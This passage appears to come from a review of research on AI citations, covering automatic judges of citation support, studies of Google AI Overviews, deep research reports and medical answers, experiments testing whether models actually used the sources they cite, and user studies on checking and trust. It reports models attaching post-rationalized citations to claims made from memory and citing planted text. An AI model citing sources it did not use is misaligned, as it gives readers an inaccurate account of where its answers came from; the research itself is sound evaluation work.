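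0.95*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*) = 0.20 + 0.75*x*

A system whose sources support 90% of its statements scores 87.5%, and one whose sources support 40% scores 50%. The scores rank the two systems correctly but shrink the gap between them from 50 points to 37.5. When the true rate is 80%, the two kinds of error cancel and the score is correct, but one in five of the statements the judge rejects is in fact supported. The ranking goes wrong if the judge is more lenient with one system's writing style than with another's.

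Upadhyay and colleagues found the same pattern in the next year's evaluation, which used longer questions with several parts. The judge was GPT-OSS 120B, which developers can download and run themselves. Its scores ranked the systems in roughly the same order as NIST's judges did but varied much more on individual questions. These results support using an automatic judge to choose between two versions of a system, but they are weak grounds for presenting its verdict on a particular sentence to readers as settled.

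TREC's scores are not comparable with those of the 2023 audit, because TREC gives half credit for partial support and, to save money, judges only the first citation after each sentence. The tram answer has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60 under these rules. These scores would fall to 0.50 and 0.40 if the fourth sentence had listed its irrelevant page first. Precision and recall are always equal when every sentence has a citation, so a gap between them means that some sentences have none. One entry in 2024 scored 0.70 for precision and 0.45 for recall, which implies that over a third of its sentences had no citation.

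### Google's AI Overviews

The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to test AI Overviews, the written answers that Google places above its search results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers, in October 2025. It repeated them in February 2026, after Google had replaced its Gemini 2 model with Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article.

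Far fewer overviews went through the check for support. Many citations in AI Overviews link to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi kept only overviews in which every citation did so and its software could find the passage. That left 158 questions on which to compare the two models. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gives the results:

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
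|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Overviews were therefore right more often after the change, but fewer of them were both right and fully supported. If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, the fall from 52% to 38% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the decline was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

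The Times article describes 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, and so does The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. In Webb's account they are shares of all the overviews. As shares of the correct ones they would be 42% and 60%. (Combining the newspaper's version with its accuracy figures would put the share both correct and supported at 54% and then 40%, which happens to be close to Webb's numbers.)

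Oumi judged an overview correct if it answered the question, but fully supported only if its sources backed every claim in it. An overview that gives the right date from a good source and adds one unsupported detail therefore counts among the 56%. Oumi also compared each claim with the linked passages, not the whole pages, so a claim with support further down the page could count as unsupported.

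On a larger set of 1,609 questions, tested with Gemini 3 only, the results differed greatly depending on whether individual claims or whole overviews were counted. Sources supported 67% of the 4,876 claims, but only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported. The headline figure that about half of the answers are untrustworthy and the figure that one third of the claims are unsupported describe the same answers.

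In one example from the Times, Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. It cited a Facebook post that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was inexact about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. In another example, Google reported no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member.

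A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told the Times that the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies to the first objection that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about three percentage points. This is a reasonable answer about accuracy, but it doesn't address whether sources support the statements.

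The second point is stronger. According to The Decoder, OpenAI built SimpleQA for models without internet access and kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the results are a poor estimate of how often ordinary searches go wrong. They are better evidence of the change between the two models, because both were given the same questions. But Google can write a different overview for the same search seconds later, so some answers would have changed without a new model.

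Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for building AI models. Webb's article promotes these tools along with HallOumi, the company's model for detecting unsupported claims. The judge in this study was an improved version, HallOumi++, which outsiders could not test because Oumi had not released it. Webb reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives in a hand check of 25 correct overviews. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and Oumi chose and checked its own judge.

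### Research reports

Deep research systems write reports with dozens of citations, too many for most readers to check. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave such systems 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out each statement with a citation and merged repetitions of the same fact from the same page. Other software downloaded the cited page, and the model judged whether the page supported the statement.

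*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) sets out the formulas for the two scores:

Citation accuracy = the average over all tasks of (supported pairs ÷ all pairs)

Effective citations = supported pairs in all tasks ÷ number of tasks

A pair is a statement and the page it cites. Accuracy is averaged over tasks, so a report with one citation counts as much as a report with a hundred. If the cited page supports the statement in a system's only pair for one task and in 50 of its 100 pairs for another, the system's accuracy is 75%, although only 51 of its 101 pairs have support.

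| System, as of 2025 | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8.4 |

These averages imply that a Gemini report contained roughly 25 cited statements that their sources did not support, and a Perplexity Deep Research report about 3. A reader who samples a few citations would notice a smaller difference between the two. Dead links may explain part of Gemini's result, since Rao and colleagues found that 18.5% of the web links it cited on these tasks did not work.

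Citation accuracy measures precision. It excludes uncited statements, so a report with three good citations and two hundred uncited statements would score 100%. When Hirsch and colleagues also counted uncited statements, the three open-source systems they tested had recall between 7% and 59%.

*DREAM* (2026) compared three open-source agents and also penalized missing citations. Two of the agents scored 4.8 and 1.0 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely cited a source for their claims. One of these, Smolagents Open Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6, still had the best scores of the three for factual accuracy, writing and reasoning. A report can therefore be well written and fairly accurate but almost impossible for its reader to check.

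A statement in a research report may draw on several pages, which makes it hard to judge from one passage. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a multi-step checking agent. On a set of claims from research reports, its verdicts were right 27.5 percentage points more often than those of SAFE, an established automatic fact-checker. This test measured whether claims were true, not whether the cited pages supported them, but its labeling method is useful for measuring support too. The researchers published a written reason with each label so that others could challenge it, and they revised the labels over several rounds. On other test sets, most of the agent's remaining disagreements with the official labels seemed to come from differences between annotators.

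### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system for testing whether sources support medical answers. The researchers asked seven models 800 common medical questions and used software to check about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its statements still lacked adequate support.

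The judge was again a language model. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. *MedCite* (2025) scores medical citations automatically and reports that its results correlate well with experts' labels. These findings don't show that medical citations are easier to judge than those in TREC, where agreement was 56%, because the studies used different labels and texts.

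Other studies of medical citations are narrower than their headlines may suggest. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. For example, a trial in adults might fully support a sentence about a drug's usual dose but still be the wrong source for a parent asking about a small child's dose.

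Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, mainly addressed the first question. They examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for clinicians, gave in reply to 150 prompts, and confirmed no fabrications. They state that they did not assess whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared references on orthopedic surgery with PubMed records and found 49.34% correct in every detail. The researchers call this an upper bound on reliability, because a perfectly written reference can still be irrelevant. This holds if a reliable reference must be both correct in every detail and relevant. But a reference with a misspelled author's name may still support its claim, so the share of references that support their claims could exceed 49.34%.

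In September 2026, Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* reported that leading models now cite real papers for claims those papers never made. It summarized a preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues, who had three models with web search write 270 review articles on heart medicine and then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were outright fabrications. In 77% of the errors, the PubMed number belonged to a different article from the one named.

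By that description, the main error is a mismatch between a reference and its identifier, which a lookup can catch without anyone reading the paper. In a test of this task on 270 references that experts had already judged, an automatic checker caught 60 of the 62 with problems and wrongly flagged about 3 of the other 208. The description doesn't show how often the papers failed to support the text. A checker for support would have to compare each paper with the sentence that cites it, and its accuracy could be much lower.

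## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can pass every check described so far and still be a post-rationalization, attached to a statement that the model wrote from memory. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

1. The document is among those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

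The answer doesn't show whether the third condition holds, so researchers test it by changing the documents and running the model again. Wallat and colleagues derive two predictions from the definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or get the information from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant material, the citation should stay where it was, provided the answer stays the same.

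### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to give answers with citations.

1. The model answered a question from five Wikipedia passages and marked which passage each phrase came from.
2. The researchers took one of those phrases, usually only a few words such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
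3. They ran the model again with the altered passage among its documents.
4. They looked for the same phrase in the new answer and noted whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

The words "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage give no information about penguins, so a model that chose citations by meaning would ignore them. When the altered passage was chosen at random, Command R+ cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages the model had predicted to be relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

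The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but that figure comes from passages the researchers had altered to induce unfaithful citations, so it doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A phrase can also have several citations, so the model may have cited the altered passage as well as the original. The percentages also exclude the 30% to 37% of new answers in which the researchers could not find the old phrase.

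The test also can't show that an answer came from memory, because the model may have read the answer in the right passage and then chosen the citation by matching words. In both cases, the citation doesn't reliably show where the answer came from.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They required exactly one citation per sentence and planted the four consecutive words from a sentence that had the most letters in total.

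In one example, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still among its passages.

Some of these changes might have happened without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan added a control:

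Attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

The table shows why this matters, using their results on Natural Questions, a set of real questions from search users.

| Passage that received the words | Cites it with the words | Cites it without them | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 14.0% | 0% | 14.0 points |
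| Swapped in from another question | 10.8% | 0% | 10.8 points |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting only the matching sentence | 13.0% | 0% | 13.0 points |

The test used only passages that the first answer already cited, so without the planted words the citation rate is 100% by definition. The 84.1% in the third row is therefore not evidence that the model will cite anything, and altering the passage actually led it to drop some citations. The raw rates on the other three datasets, between 79% and 90%, are just as meaningless. The fourth row counts a citation only if it is attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words, and it shows a real effect, though from only 69 cases. Wallat and colleagues matched phrases in a similar way, so their 55% is probably not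 an artifact of this kind, but they ran no control to confirm it.

For passages the model retrieved but did not cite, the attributable rates were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages. RAGTruth uses other web pages and produces longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains its lower rate. A rate measured on one collection of documents therefore may not hold for another.

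Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a rival explanation. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words, so the model may have cited it because it was following that instruction. This explanation seems strained for the fragment "Heath Ledger plays the", but four words can also contain a whole fact, such as "released in November 1968". The researchers did not check the cases by hand to see how often each explanation fits.

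### Removing the evidence, or changing it

Another approach is to take the cited document away and see whether the model still makes the claim. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, expresses this as a formula:

Influence = P(claim | document present) − P(claim | document removed)

The score can be misleadingly low when the model can answer without the source. Suppose a model gives 1968 as the year of George Harrison's first solo album with probability 0.97 when it has an encyclopedia entry and 0.95 when it doesn't. The influence is only 0.02, even though the model may have taken the date from the entry when it was there and produced it from training only when it was gone. The score can also be low if two retrieved pages both give the date, because removing either one leaves the other.

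Removing documents can also reveal the influence of ones the answer doesn't cite. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes an answer about the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood that cited exactly the two pages it should have. When the researchers removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time, removing one of the cited pages had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited pages changed the answer or its citations. This is a single example, and irrelevant text can change a model's output without serving as evidence for it.

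Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed the evidence instead of removing it. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that gave the original number had answered from memory. For example, after they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, a model still wrote 1037 and cited two of the altered passages.

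In six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory. The rate tended to rise with size within the Qwen family, but the researchers did not test larger models. In the four biggest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as claims from the passages, so a missing citation did not indicate that a claim came from memory.

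Two details of the method had a large effect on these rates. The researchers first changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the original date there. Fixing this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also depended on the size of the change. The same model kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the false one was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model can reasonably reject an absurd date, so small changes give the fairer test. Even then, a model might normally use a passage but not follow the altered version, and the test would wrongly count its answer as coming from memory.

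This experiment also shows that removing passages can be a badly misleading test. The 7-billion-parameter model could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but for 191 of these it followed the altered passages when it was given them. A removal test would suggest that the passages hardly mattered for those 191 claims, because the model could answer without them, but they determined its answer. Across the six models, scores from removing one passage at a time ranked a claim from memory above a claim from the passages 54% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

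Abbas and colleagues also tried automatic support checkers, which did no better than guessing. They attribute this to post-rationalization, which a check for support can't detect. That is true for ordinary documents, but here the altered passages contradicted every claim the model made from memory, so a good checker should have detected those claims. The result is better evidence that those particular checkers, all small entailment models, were weak.

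### Naming a law and applying it

Legal answers often name the rule that supposedly decides the case. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case the same, changed the rule, and checked whether the verdict changed. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A model that applies the law should find a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but probably not of Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

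The researchers tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, which was easy because the instructions required them to name it and the question usually included it. Changing the authority changed the verdict in 30% to 77% of human rights and US Supreme Court cases, depending on the model and test, and in 43% to 50% of questions about confidentiality agreements.

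An unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, since two rules can lead to the same outcome. The fairest figures come from 12 questions about confidentiality agreements where the correct answers differed, and models changed their verdicts on 50% to 67% of these. On the rest, they gave the same verdict to two questions with opposite answers, whether they had ignored the clause or misread it. Some changes elsewhere may mean little, because rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in a set of human rights cases.

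A fourth test gives the lowest figures but is the hardest to interpret. The researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the text alone, and the models changed their answers in 0% to 22% of cases. If the remaining text was enough to determine the correct answer, the models were right to keep theirs. Each test used about 30 cases per model, so the individual percentages are uncertain. The models had no retrieved documents to cite, but the result still applies to any reader who takes the name of a law as a sign that the model applied it.

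### What happens inside the model

All these experiments infer a cause from the model's output. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using activation patching. As a model reads, each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, at every word. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see what changes.

They gave the model pairs of prompts with the same question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" One prompt included the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The other had an irrelevant document with a similar structure. After giving the answer, the model could either open a square bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a period. Let *D* be the model's score for the bracket minus its score for the period. The effect of copying activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant one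 is

(*D* after copying − *D* in the irrelevant run) ÷ (*D* in the relevant run − *D* in the irrelevant run)

A result of 1 means that the copied activations fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means that they had no effect.

Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both prompts. Van Dort and Heuss think the model marks the name there as one that also appears in the document. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, although they should be if the model cites a document because it took the answer from there.

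The researchers also strengthened the parts of the model involved in citing by 20%. The model then added a citation in more than 90% of the cases where it had wrongly left one out, and its answers stayed about as accurate. This suggests that citing is at least partly separate from answering, which would help explain the Batman example, where the planted words added Ledger's name to a passage that already mentioned the Joker.

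The study doesn't show that the two processes are fully separate, because van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer. They also studied one small model with one document at a time. In that setting, matching names is a sensible way to tell a relevant document from an irrelevant one. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

### What training on correct answers does

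A search agent rewarded for correct answers might get better at citing evidence as it gets better at finding it. Khan and Bhuyan ran their planting test on three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the Qwen model they had already tested.

They found no improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model by at most 4.3 points on any dataset, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. R-Search followed the planted words more often than the original on all four datasets, but only the difference on RAGTruth was reliable (5.9% against 2.9%).

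The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a fall from 14% to 10%. It also gave every model the same five passages, but these agents learned to run their own searches and might cite differently when they do. Because the agents had extra training on search tasks as well as a different kind of reward, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

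Still, there is little reason to expect these rewards to help, because an agent isn't penalized for citing the wrong passage if its answer is right. The reward that Zhang and colleagues designed covers citations, but it checks only whether the cited pages support the answer. An agent that guesses correctly and then finds a matching page gets the same reward as one that worked from the page. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) rewards agents for reasoning that fits what they retrieved and for answers that fit their reasoning. This comes closer to rewarding agents for using their sources, but it doesn't examine citations.

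*SelfCite* (2025) turns the removal test into a reward:

Reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

The reward is high when the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the other sentences are not. But if the model can produce the statement from memory, the statement is probable given either set of sentences, so the reward does little to favor the right citation. Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test during training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words, which doesn't require a second model as a judge. Developers would have to vary where they put the words, though, or the model might learn to ignore the ends of passages.

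### If the source supports the claim, does it matter whether the model used it?

Whether the model used the source it cites hardly matters to a reader who opens that source. An encyclopedia entry that gives 1968 is evidence for the date of Harrison's album however the model arrived at the date. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this kind of link corroborative and points out that it doesn't depend on the model, because the same sources would back the same sentence if another model produced it. Similarly, a historian who remembers a date and looks up a reference afterward hasn't deceived anyone. Insisting on faithful citations would also mean rejecting nearly every system that adds citations after writing, although Saxena and colleagues found that those citations supported more of the answers.

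Abbas and colleagues disagree, writing that a page which did not produce a claim offers "evidence lacking confirmatory power". That goes too far, because the encyclopedia entry still confirms the date. Wallat and colleagues argue more convincingly that in law and medicine, the documents are complex and a model's biases can affect the answer, so checking whether the documents support it may require understanding them closely. A reader who can't do that has to trust that the system used them properly.

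Suppose a reader checks ten of a model's citations and finds that all ten support its claims. If the model took its answers from the documents, this is evidence that it reads documents accurately and should also do so with documents it has never seen. If it answered from memory, the checks show only that its memory matched the documents on ten facts. The difference matters when a document changes. A shop might cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 after the model's training. A model that relies on memory could then write "30 days" and cite the new policy. Anyone who opened the policy would see the error, but a reader reassured by ten good citations probably won't open it.

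Post-rationalization can also distort an answer even when every citation is accurate. For example, a model already biased toward a treatment may cite the one study that supports it and omit four that don't.

The value of faithfulness depends on how accurate the documents are. After Abbas and colleagues altered the passages about the first iPhone, a model faithfully cited the altered text for the false claim that Apple released the phone in 1967. When a model answers questions about a shop's own refund policy, the builder should want it to follow the document every time. On the open web, where anyone can publish a false page, the model's memory is a useful check on the documents.

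The largest Qwen model flagged possible errors in the altered passages in about a quarter of the test cases, while the smaller models almost never did. For example, when the passages put the last season of *Jersey Shore* in 2029, the largest model reported that date with its citations and added that the passages might contain an error. This is more useful to a reader than repeating the false date without comment or silently replacing it.

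A builder can test whether a model used the source it cites without seeing inside the model. The builder slightly changes a few values in a copy of the documents, including in the titles, and asks the model about them. If the model gives the old value but cites the changed page, that suggests the value didn't come from that page.

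## Whether readers check, and what citations do to their trust

Before anyone reads an answer, a builder can test whether its sources exist, support its statements and were used by the model, but only readers decide whether to open them.

### What people say and what they do

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, whether they verify what the models tell them. Of these, 38% said they always do, 51% selectively and 11% never. The paper cites two other surveys that found less checking. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on output without verifying it. In the other, by EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified what AI gave them.

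The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is hard to interpret. Ryser and colleagues also showed participants an example of a hallucination, which may have encouraged some to present themselves as careful. Some participants said they always verified output but also admitted relying uncritically on the model's summaries.

People who checked selectively often decided based on how much was at stake or whether something looked odd. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", a rule that misses errors in answers that seem plausible.

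Studies that record behavior find less checking than the 38% figure suggests. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates used nine chatbots and judged the accuracy of the answers. The researchers did not mention the references to them. Click rates were about 12% for ChatGPT and no higher for any other system. The students hovered over references more often, up to about 22% of the time, and in many systems hovering brings up a preview. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references the researchers had rated poorly.

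Twelve students are too few to rank nine products. The paper's main text also doesn't explain whether the rates are percentages of answers or of individual references. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so clicking 12% of them would mean opening about one page per answer, a reasonable spot check. If the students instead clicked at least one reference in 12% of answers, they left the other 88% unchecked.

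Three larger experiments also recorded checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 197 people asked a chatbot their own questions and got answers with citation numbers. They could see a source's web address by resting the mouse over its number, and did so for 9.8% of the answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a chatbot's help, and clicked on at least one source for 26% of the answers that had any. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered questions with a chatbot's help and could use any website, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

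| Study | What counted as checking | How much people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues | Saying that one verifies output | 38% always, 11% never |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking on a reference | At most about 12% |
| Ding and colleagues | Resting the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers; 58% of people never did |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking on a source | 26% of answers with sources; 61% of people never did |
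| Yazan and colleagues | Opening any web page that was not an AI tool | 41% of people for every question, 32% for none |

People differ widely in how often they check sources, and an average doesn't show this. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, 45 opened one every time they could, and the other 74 did so some of the time. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split between people who always looked elsewhere and people who never did. If a developer sees that users click on sources for a quarter of answers, most of those clicks may therefore come from a few careful people rather than from typical users who each check every fourth answer.

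The last row of the table shows far more checking than the others, partly because it counts visits to any website. A button below the chatbot opened a page of Google results for the question, and participants were encouraged to use it. The chatbot also gave working links to its own sources, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited. Clicks on citations can therefore greatly understate how much people check. Checking other sources is also sensible, since a reader who doubts an answer has some reason to doubt the sources chosen to support it.

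### What links did to trust in AI search

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment to test whether links make people trust an answer more. In early 2024 they recruited 4,927 people chosen to resemble the US adult population. Everyone read answers to the same nine queries, five on policy debates such as whether gun control reduces crime and four on topics such as inflation and adult vaccines. Google's AI search generated the answers, and the researchers did not change the text.

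The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. One group saw the answers with all links removed, and another saw them with clickable links. The other four groups saw the answers without links but with another change, such as a layout resembling ordinary search results.

After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The researchers reversed the rating for bias and averaged the five ratings to get a trust score. Participants used the same scale to rate how willing they were to share the answer with an interested friend. The table compares each group with the one that saw plain AI answers.

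| What participants saw | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| The same text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Colors marking how well the web supported each statement | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| The share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |

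Links raised trust by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, or about 0.08 standard deviations. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the main analysis suggests. That analysis treats each person's nine ratings as separate pieces of evidence, and it gives a probability below 0.1% that a result this large would arise by chance. When Li and Aral repeatedly shuffled the group assignments and recalculated the effect, the probability was 3% for trust and 4% for sharing. By the same test, the difference in trust between AI answers and ordinary search results could easily be chance (27%), although the paper presents it as a main finding.

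The colors lowered trust more than the links raised it. Green marked statements with similar content on the web, and orange marked those with conflicting content or none. Trust fell when an answer had both colors, and fell further when it had only orange. A developer who wanted only to raise users' trust would therefore add links and leave out the colors, even though the colors give readers more information about which statements to doubt.

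### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral report that links raised trust even when they were invalid. They tested this within the group that saw links, using seven of the nine queries. For each person, they chose three of the seven at random and replaced one link in each answer with an invalid one. The invalid link was broken for five of the seven queries and opened an irrelevant page for the other two.

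Answers with a bad link scored 0.02 points lower for trust and 0.01 lower for sharing, and neither difference was statistically reliable. The margin of error on the trust result allows for a loss of up to about 0.05 points, around half of the gain from having links at all. For the irrelevant pages alone, the margin is about 0.13 points either way, which is larger than that gain. The experiment therefore shows that one bad link did little harm to trust. It can't show that readers would trust a set of irrelevant sources as much as a set of good ones, because the researchers never made every link in an answer bad.

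A broken link also looks normal until someone clicks on it. People who saw links made 0.33 more clicks per page, counting clicks anywhere on the page, and spent about six seconds longer on each page than people who didn't. Even if all the extra clicks were on links, that is only about one click for every three answers, and not always on the bad link. With so little checking, a large difference in effect between good and bad links was unlikely.

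The answer about inflation contained a more worrying error, which the researchers had not planted. Asked how governments fight inflation, Google's system had included higher spending and lower taxes, which are policies for fighting deflation. One of its links led to an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so readers could have caught the mistake by opening the article, and perhaps from its title alone. Yet this was one of only three queries for which links significantly raised both trust and willingness to share.

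Li and Aral also report that people who trusted the answers more spent less time on them, which they suggest may reflect less critical evaluation. The effect was tiny. Each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less on a page that typically took most of a minute, and trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in time.

### Citations chosen at random

Ding and colleagues invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject, and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five.

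The citations came from a Google search for pages relevant to GPT-4's finished answer, so GPT-4 had not used them to write it. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the researchers replaced these pages with ones found for earlier participants' questions. Someone who asked about the Moon might therefore have seen a citation for a page about tax, but could have recognized the mismatch only from the page's address.

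Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. A single citation produced most of the increase in trust here, although voters on a public website had preferred answers with more citations.

The paper's abstract says that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but its own regression gives only weak support for this. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with none. Random ones scored 0.268 points lower than relevant ones, so their advantage over no citations was

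0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points

The paper does not test this difference. Judging from the number of ratings and how much they vary, the difference has a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is greater, because the regression treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. The experiment is good evidence that readers trust answers with citations somewhat more, but it doesn't establish that random citations also increase trust.

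The gap in trust between answers with relevant citations and answers with random ones is also hard to explain. Participants could notice that a citation was random only by resting the mouse on it, which they did for about one answer in ten. If noticing caused the whole 0.268-point gap, it would have to lower trust in each checked answer by about 2.7 points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, less than a point below the averages for cited answers in general. Chance differences between the two groups of participants may explain much of the gap.

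### Does checking lower trust?

Participants who checked a citation tended to rate the answer lower. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from an idea they draw from the philosopher Annette Baier, that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. Secretly following a friend's car home, for example, looks like distrust. On this view, citations raise trust because they make monitoring possible, but a reader who checks one shows a lack of trust.

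The result fits that idea, but it can't show that checking reduces trust. The researchers decided at random who saw citations, but participants decided for themselves whether to check them. There are at least three possible explanations:

- People who already doubted an answer checked it.
- People checked, disliked what they saw and lowered their rating, since they gave the rating afterward.
- Some questions or some people produced both more checking and lower ratings.

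Another result counts somewhat against the second explanation. If seeing an irrelevant address had damaged people's trust in the chatbot, their later ratings should have fallen. The researchers compared each person's ratings for the three questions before a check and the three after it, and found no significant change, even when the citation was random. But there were only 193 checks, so the study could have missed a modest fall.

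The study's measure of checking adds more uncertainty, because it counted a mouse passing over a citation number as a check. This can happen by accident, and is more likely with five citations than with one. In the five-citation group, 58% of people "checked" at least once, compared with 25% in the one-citation group. People who checked deliberately saw only a web address, so they could judge whether the source looked relevant but not whether it supported the answer.

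A better test would automatically open the cited passage for a random half of readers. If their trust rose when the passage supported the answer and fell when it didn't, checking would be working as it should. If their trust fell in both cases, that would be a problem.

### When sources helped people reject wrong answers

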